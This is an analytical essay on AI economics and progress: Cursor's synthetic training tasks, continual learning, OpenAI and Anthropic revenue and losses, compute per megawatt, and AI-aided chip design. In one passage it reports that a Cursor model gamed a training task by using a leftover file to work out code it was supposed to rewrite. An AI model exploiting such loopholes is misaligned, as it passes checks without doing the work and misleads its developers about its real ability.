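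AI companies already own the records of how their own engineers use the models. For the software feedback loop, a few thousand of these expert users may be more useful than millions of outside customers.

Even with permission, most sessions contain little that is new. Patel concedes that each extra copy of a model will learn less than the ones before it. Cursor had a similar problem with its training exercises. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, reports that the model came to solve most of them, so the company had to select and create harder ones, and used 25 times as many artificial tasks as for the previous version.

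In one type of task, an agent deletes a feature from a real program and the model has to rebuild it. The program's existing tests then check the result. Developers can run such a task as often as they like and score every attempt, while a customer normally asks for something only once. The artificial tasks also had loopholes. In one case, the model found a leftover file and used it to work out part of the code it was supposed to rewrite.

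Cursor probably has as much incentive as any company to rely on customers' use, and it has already built the systems to do so. Its decision to make so many artificial tasks is therefore good evidence that ordinary use isn't yet enough. Other developers buy tasks from specialist firms such as Mechanize, which would make little sense if their customers supplied equally good ones for free.

This training has had mixed results. In July 2026, Cursor published scores on a benchmark made from real sessions in its editor. Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% at an average cost of $0.55 per task, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 72.9% at $18.02 on its most expensive setting. Access to customers had not given Cursor the most capable model, even for the kind of work those customers do. But Composer, though built on the free Chinese model Kimi K2.5, came close to GPT-5.5, which scored 64.3% at about eight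 times the cost. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of Composer's quality came from customers' reactions.

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor is a larger test of whether customers' use makes models more capable. The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor* reports that SpaceX completed the $60 billion purchase in August and that Elon Musk told the staff SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors. The two companies had already worked together on Grok 4.5, released in July, which Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, calls the first model SpaceXAI trained with Cursor. By 30 November the editor had become Grok Build, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026). In May, Cursor had said it expected a major leap from combining the companies' data and methods with ten times as much compute. If the leap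 comes, it will be hard to tell how much of it came from the data and how much from the compute.

### Continual learning at the end of 2026

Cursor's five-hour updates are the nearest commercial equivalent to the continual learning that Patel describes, but they make small improvements to one shared model, Composer. It doesn't gradually become specialised in a particular customer's business, although Cursor says it is exploring versions for specific organisations.

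The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same set of weights, so training it on new material can overwrite what it learned before. In January 2026, Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* described the usual ways around this. Developers mix old material with the new, or freeze the model and train a small set of additional weights, which works for minor changes but not for large new skills. Kongsilp used both methods and still found signs that unbalanced training material narrowed the model's abilities. A commercial chatbot's apparent memory is usually a store of notes, separate from the weights, that the model can consult.

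Google has published two more ambitious designs. Titans keeps the main model fixed and adds a small memory module that updates its own weights in response to surprising input. Nested Learning divides a model into layers that change quickly and layers that change slowly, so new information doesn't immediately disturb old knowledge. The test model for Nested Learning, HOPE, had at most 1.3 billion parameters, compared with an estimated trillion for Gemini 3 Pro. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". Google had not tested whether HOPE could learn new skills in real settings.

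Sholto Douglas, then at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. With less than four weeks of the year left, no leading company appears to have released a general-purpose model whose weights keep changing as it works for customers. *Position* (June 2026) observes that systems trained by reinforcement learning typically stop learning once companies deploy them, even when useful feedback keeps arriving. *CLaaS* (June 2026) proposes a service that would update an agent's model from its daily work, using one attempt at each task, as in real customer use.

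Some researchers think the remaining problem is smaller than it looks. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, from October, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", and he and Javed call artificial training data "a big mistake" because the world is far more complex than any simulation. Reed made a similar argument but accepted programming as an exception, and Cursor's heavy use of artificial tasks is consistent with that exception.

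Solving forgetting would remove only one of the obstacles. A model that retained every lesson would still need a way to separate true lessons from false ones, and misleading feedback from Kongsilp's polite customers would have a more lasting effect. Such a model would also be harder to test, as Patel pointed out, and *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk by a researcher in the field, warns that many alignment methods also assume a single, unchanging model. Cursor's automatic tests before each release show that a company can check a model several times a day. But in April 2025, OpenAI's automatic tests missed a problem with GPT-4o that people noticed.

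## Whether sales can pay for ever more computing power

Even if developers learn little from customers' sessions, customers still pay for chips. In the best-known early case, video game players unknowingly paid for chips that were also useful for AI. A game redraws its picture dozens of times a second, and each picture takes millions of small calculations that don't depend on one another. Companies such as Nvidia therefore built graphics processors (GPUs), which do huge numbers of simple calculations at once, and people who wanted better-looking games bought them. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, which GPUs also do well.

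In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student at the University of Toronto, trained the image-recognition network AlexNet on two Nvidia cards in a bedroom at his parents' house (Hsu 2025, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*). The cards were GTX 580s (Dive into Deep Learning, *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*), a gaming model that Nvidia had launched at about $500. Almost none of the leading papers on computer vision used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all of them did afterwards.

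The public also supplied the pictures that AlexNet learned from, which were 1.2 million labelled photographs in ImageNet. Fei-Fei Li's team at Stanford had gathered ImageNet's photographs from the internet, where people had posted them for their own reasons.

Games subsidised AI, but there was no feedback loop, because better image-recognition networks didn't increase game sales. Researchers got the benefit of nearly two decades of chip development for the price of two gaming cards. Nobody can repeat that at today's scale. AI is now the main reason for making the most advanced of these chips, so AI customers and investors have to pay for them.

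### What ChatGPT's users pay

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free preview in November 2022. In January 2023, Microsoft announced a new investment in the company, reportedly of $10 billion. This fits well with Kurzweil's claim that success attracts resources, since investors were paying for what such a popular product might one day earn. By November 2026, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

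According to a Chinese news report, *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙 [Sun], 2026), nearly 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users pay for it. Half of OpenAI's revenue comes from businesses and half from consumers, which works out at about $17 a month for each paying user. By the end of August, advertising was bringing in $1 billion a year, less than a dollar a year for each user who doesn't pay.

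The even split is new. OpenAI's finance chief said that business revenue doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, while consumer revenue grew by 20%. Working backwards from the third quarter gives these figures:

| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | $4.2 billion | $5 billion |
| Businesses | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |
| Total | $6.7 billion | $10 billion |

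The total for the second quarter matches what OpenAI reportedly took in, so the growth rates are at least consistent. Businesses accounted for about three-quarters of the increase. OpenAI has put more resources into Codex, its coding agent, and dropped its video app, so its new revenue increasingly comes from products that its own researchers can use.

### Two sets of accounts

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion. According to RTTNews, the company spent $7.5 billion on serving customers and $5.7 billion on sales and marketing, which together used up all the revenue. Investors therefore paid for nearly all of the $19.2 billion spent on research and development. More than half of that research money went to Microsoft for services.

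The position improved in 2026 but remained far from self-financing. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, gives an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, puts the operating loss at $13.5 billion. (Adjusted figures usually leave out items such as staff pay in shares.) Anthropic's accounts for the same quarter look very different:

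| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating loss | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Share of costs that sales covered | 43% | 97% |
| Adjusted operating result | $10.9 billion loss | $2.5 billion profit |
| Share of adjusted costs that sales covered | 48% | 118% |

Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. Anthropic therefore reports more revenue than it would under OpenAI's method, but its reported costs rise by the same amount, so the difference in accounting doesn't explain the gap between the two companies' losses.

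So one leading company can roughly cover its costs while developing some of the most capable models in the world, and another with far more users can't. Businesses that pay for work are evidently a better source of money for chips than a billion users.

Growth has also become less dependable. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20% below its own plan, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Part of the reason was that GPT-6.2 was poorly received, including by some early testers. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

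Two flat months don't establish a trend, and OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. But they cast doubt on the idea that better models automatically bring in money for more chips. GPT-6.2 Astra was already cheaper than its predecessor. When rivals offer similar models, a company may have to pass most of the benefit of an improvement on to customers through lower prices, which leaves less for its research budget.

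### Who pays for the rest

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so larger companies pay for much of the construction. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Fortune reported in October that they planned to spend as much as $740 billion in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined sales, at the third-quarter rate, came to $108 billion a year, about a seventh of the $740 billion.

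The comparison exaggerates the shortfall, because data centres last for years and the four companies use many of the chips for their own advertising, search and cloud services. But The Next Web reported in October that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning their capital spending exceeded the cash their businesses brought in.

More of the money will therefore have to come from lenders. In the August 2026 interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, said he expects about $11 trillion of capital spending on AI between 2024 and 2029. In his firm's model, companies pay $6 trillion of this from their own cash and borrow the other $5 trillion. He guesses that Meta, which recently borrowed at 5–6%, would pay 8%. At that rate, interest on $5 trillion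 would be $400 billion a year, almost four times what OpenAI and Anthropic now earn together.

In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI kept 39 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. If that margin also held in the third quarter, $10 billion of sales left $3.9 billion for research, marketing and everything else. OpenAI was spending nearly $15 billion on these, so if investors stopped covering its losses, it would have to cut them by almost three-quarters. Serving fewer customers wouldn't help much, because the $3.9 billion comes from them.

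This wouldn't happen immediately. A source told Fortune that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last almost three years at the rate of the $45 billion in cash it expects to burn in 2026. But OpenAI has had trouble raising another $20 billion, even after lowering its target valuation. Doubts about one company also spread quickly to its suppliers. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 12% on the day news of OpenAI's flat revenue came out, though trouble at Nvidia contributed.

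Existing chips would keep working after an investment crash, and companies with cash could probably rent them cheaply. Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it went public in November, would be well placed to do this. With the stock of chips nearly fixed, research would depend more on improving software, and the evidence on diminishing returns is most uncertain for that case. A crash would greatly slow the commercial route to an intelligence explosion, but it might leave fewer companies in control of the remaining compute.

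### What a megawatt earns

Dylan Patel is much more optimistic about the finances. He says that AI chips drawing a megawatt of electricity cost a laboratory about $10–15 million a year, and that Anthropic has brought in as much as $50 million a year in revenue from a megawatt. A company can therefore spend $10 on serving customers, take in $50 and spend the remaining $40 on training.

These returns apply only to the chips that serve customers. By his account, a leading laboratory uses about 40% of its compute for that and 60% for research and training, which bring in nothing immediately. He also says that OpenAI and Anthropic each started 2026 with about 2 gigawatts (2,000 megawatts) or slightly less and would end it with more than 5. Assuming that each had about 4 gigawatts in the third quarter, his figures fit the published accounts quite well:

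| Revenue at an annual rate, third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $68 billion | $40 billion |
| Per megawatt serving customers | $42 million | $25 million |
| Per megawatt of all compute | $17 million | $10 million |

With compute at $10–15 million per megawatt, Anthropic's sales cover the cost of all its chips, with some left for staff and other expenses. OpenAI's sales cover the chips at best. This explains how OpenAI loses more than $10 billion a quarter even though both companies make a large profit on each answer they sell. Dylan Patel relayed a belief that OpenAI might turn a profit in the third quarter, which was far too optimistic.

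His main prediction, based on the same numbers, is that OpenAI and Anthropic will control most of the world's usable AI compute towards the end of 2028 if current trends continue. He says they will take about 30% of the compute added worldwide in 2026 and 40–50% in 2027. His reason is that a laboratory with a much better model can offer more for chips. Anyone can rent chips, run a free Chinese model such as Kimi and earn slightly more than the chips cost, but such a laboratory earns several times as much from the same chips.

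This is the strongest version of the argument that sales pay for compute, because a small lead in capability becomes a lead in revenue per chip, then in chips, and then perhaps in capability again. It doesn't require the world's supply of chips to grow. However, the laboratories would be bidding against each other as well as against everyone else, so much of the gain from a better model would go to whoever owns the chips. SpaceX has already sold compute to Anthropic and Google for $25–40 million a megawatt. At $25 million, a laboratory that uses 40% of its chips for customers would need to earn more than $62 million from each megawatt serving customers to cover its compute.

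The lead in revenue also depends on selling the best model. Dylan Patel thinks that when a laboratory delays releases for safety reasons, weaker competitors catch up with the models it has on sale, so its revenue per megawatt stalls and it can no longer outbid them for chips. A company that keeps a model for its own researchers may gain in the short run from faster research, but it can afford fewer chips later.

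### Customers against researchers

Customers and researchers compete for the same chips. A company with 5 gigawatts that moved a tenth of them from serving customers to research would give up about $21 billion a year in sales, at the rate Anthropic was earning. It would gain 500 megawatts for experiments, which is a lot given Dylan Patel's estimate that the first stage of training Mythos took less than 200 megawatts for about two months.

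He expects the laboratories to make this trade more and more often. He admits that this view is unusual, since most people think most compute will end up serving customers. He argues that a company whose chips earn more will not want to pay out the profit as dividends when it could use the chips to build a system worth far more. In his view, the only reason to serve so many customers is to pay for a larger training fleet.

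His evidence that the shift has begun is weak. Anthropic adds more compute every month, but its monthly revenue gains are smaller than they were earlier in the year, and he concludes that a growing share of the new chips must be going into research. Lower prices or weaker demand would produce the same pattern. OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn looks more like the result of weak demand, since its customers hadn't increased their spending.

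If he is right, revenue from commercial deployment would fund a shift of computing power away from it, though shareholders might resist. Dwarkesh Patel suggested in the interview that a company with 20 gigawatts that moved 10% of them to training could be giving up $200 billion a year in revenue, if each gigawatt earned $100 billion a year by then. Anthropic now has public shareholders who can object to that, and OpenAI plans to go public in 2027.

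### AI that improves its own hardware

Companies can also get more compute for their money by having AI improve the hardware. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is the best-documented early example. Google's Gemini models propose changes to a piece of code, a program runs and scores each version, and the system builds further changes on the best ones. AlphaEvolve works only where a computer can do the scoring, which is true of many problems in running data centres.

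Google reported these results from its own operations:

- A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered, on average, 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide, and had been in use for more than a year.
- A better way of dividing up large multiplications made one important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%.
- A change to an arithmetic circuit removed unnecessary parts, and Google's engineers put it into the design of a coming chip.

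The savings are valuable to a company of Google's size. Alphabet plans to spend up to $205 billion on capital projects in 2026, and 0.7% of that is $1.4 billion. But they are small steps towards an intelligence explosion. Speeding up the code by 23% cut total training time by only 1%, which implies that the code took up about a twentieth of that time, so even making it instantaneous would have saved only about 5%. Google would need about 70 separate savings of 1% to halve its training time. Still, this is a feedback loop, because a Gemini model helped reduce the time needed to train Gemini models.

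More recent results in chip design are larger. OpenAI reported on 18 November 2026 that its models had improved circuits in Jalapeño, its first custom chip for running models, and that it had applied the same approach to AMD's hardware. Ferreira (2026) reports in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* that a combined measure of power, performance and area improved by 14% for AMD's next top graphics processor. The work reportedly compressed a year of development into less than five months.

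If the whole 14% went into computing power per dollar, the gain would equal about four months of ordinary progress, since Epoch AI found that computing power per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. The time saved could matter more if it applied to every generation of chips. If a chip takes three years from the first design work to mass production, saving seven months would shorten that time by about a fifth, even though manufacturing would take as long as before.

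The arrangement also illustrates the commercial route. OpenAI has ordered 6 gigawatts of AMD's processors, and AMD expected the first of them to come online from the second half of 2026. AMD wants a better product, and OpenAI wants better chips to run the models it sells. A 14% improvement in chip performance would be as useful as 14% more factories.

### Mirrors, turbines and the limits of money

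Building new chip factories is the slow part of adding computing power. Only ASML's machines can print the most advanced chips, and Carl Zeiss makes the mirrors inside them. Dylan Patel expects ASML to produce about 100 of these machines in 2030. When he said this earlier in 2026, Zeiss did not yet expect to have to make enough mirrors for even that many.

The shortage is hard to explain on financial grounds. Dwarkesh Patel estimated in the interview that about $6 billion spent on a chip factory and its equipment would produce a gigawatt of AI chips every year. At $50 million per megawatt, each gigawatt could earn $50 billion a year. That revenue would also have to cover data centres, power and a model worth paying for, but plenty would be left to buy more mirrors.

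Dylan Patel answers that a rise in demand at an AI laboratory takes years to pass through cloud companies and chip designers to the mirror maker Zeiss. Someone could give Zeiss $10 billion to expand, but would then have to do the same for every other supplier in the chain. Suppliers have to believe that the demand will last before they build anything, and the news about OpenAI's revenue gives them a reason to hesitate. Data centres and chip factories also take a long time to build, so money raised in 2026 can do little to increase the supply of chips before 2028.

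His forecast of new AI compute reflects these delays. He also agrees that the world will have more than 200 gigawatts by the end of 2028, from which the rest of the table follows:

| Year | Gigawatts added | Total at the end of the year | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 | 80 | 60% |
| 2027 | 50 | 130 | 63% |
| 2028 | 70 | 200 | 54% |
| 2029 | 90–100 | about 295 | about 48% |

New chips deliver three to five times as much performance per watt as the previous generation, so computing power will grow much faster than electricity use. But each year's addition is larger than the last by a roughly constant 20 to 30 gigawatts. The percentage growth of total gigawatts therefore falls after 2027, whereas a self-sustaining hardware loop would make it rise.

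Even this forecast may be too high. In April 2025, the International Energy Agency projected that all the world's data centres, including those not used for AI, would use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030. If 200 gigawatts of AI chips ran constantly in 2028, they would use about 1,750 terawatt-hours a year, nearly twice as much. The agency's projection predates the spending plans of 2026, and chips don't run at full power all the time. But the chips would still need new power stations, and gas turbines are already so scarce that some people buy them just to resell them.

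The cost grows as well. Dylan Patel estimates that adding 100 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a year would cost $5 trillion for the computing equipment alone, or $7–10 trillion including the buildings and power plants for later years. The upper figure is close to a tenth of the world economy. He thinks higher interest rates, local bans on data centres and hostile voters will keep companies from building as much as they want, and he hopes this will make the takeoff slow.

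Until then, the leading laboratories can grow faster than the supply of chips by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic have been tripling their compute every year. If both did so again in 2027 and 2028, their combined compute would grow from about 12 gigawatts to 36 and then 108. The last step would take 72 gigawatts, slightly more than Dylan Patel expects the whole world to add in 2028. If he is right, they couldn't both triple their compute that year, however much their customers paid.
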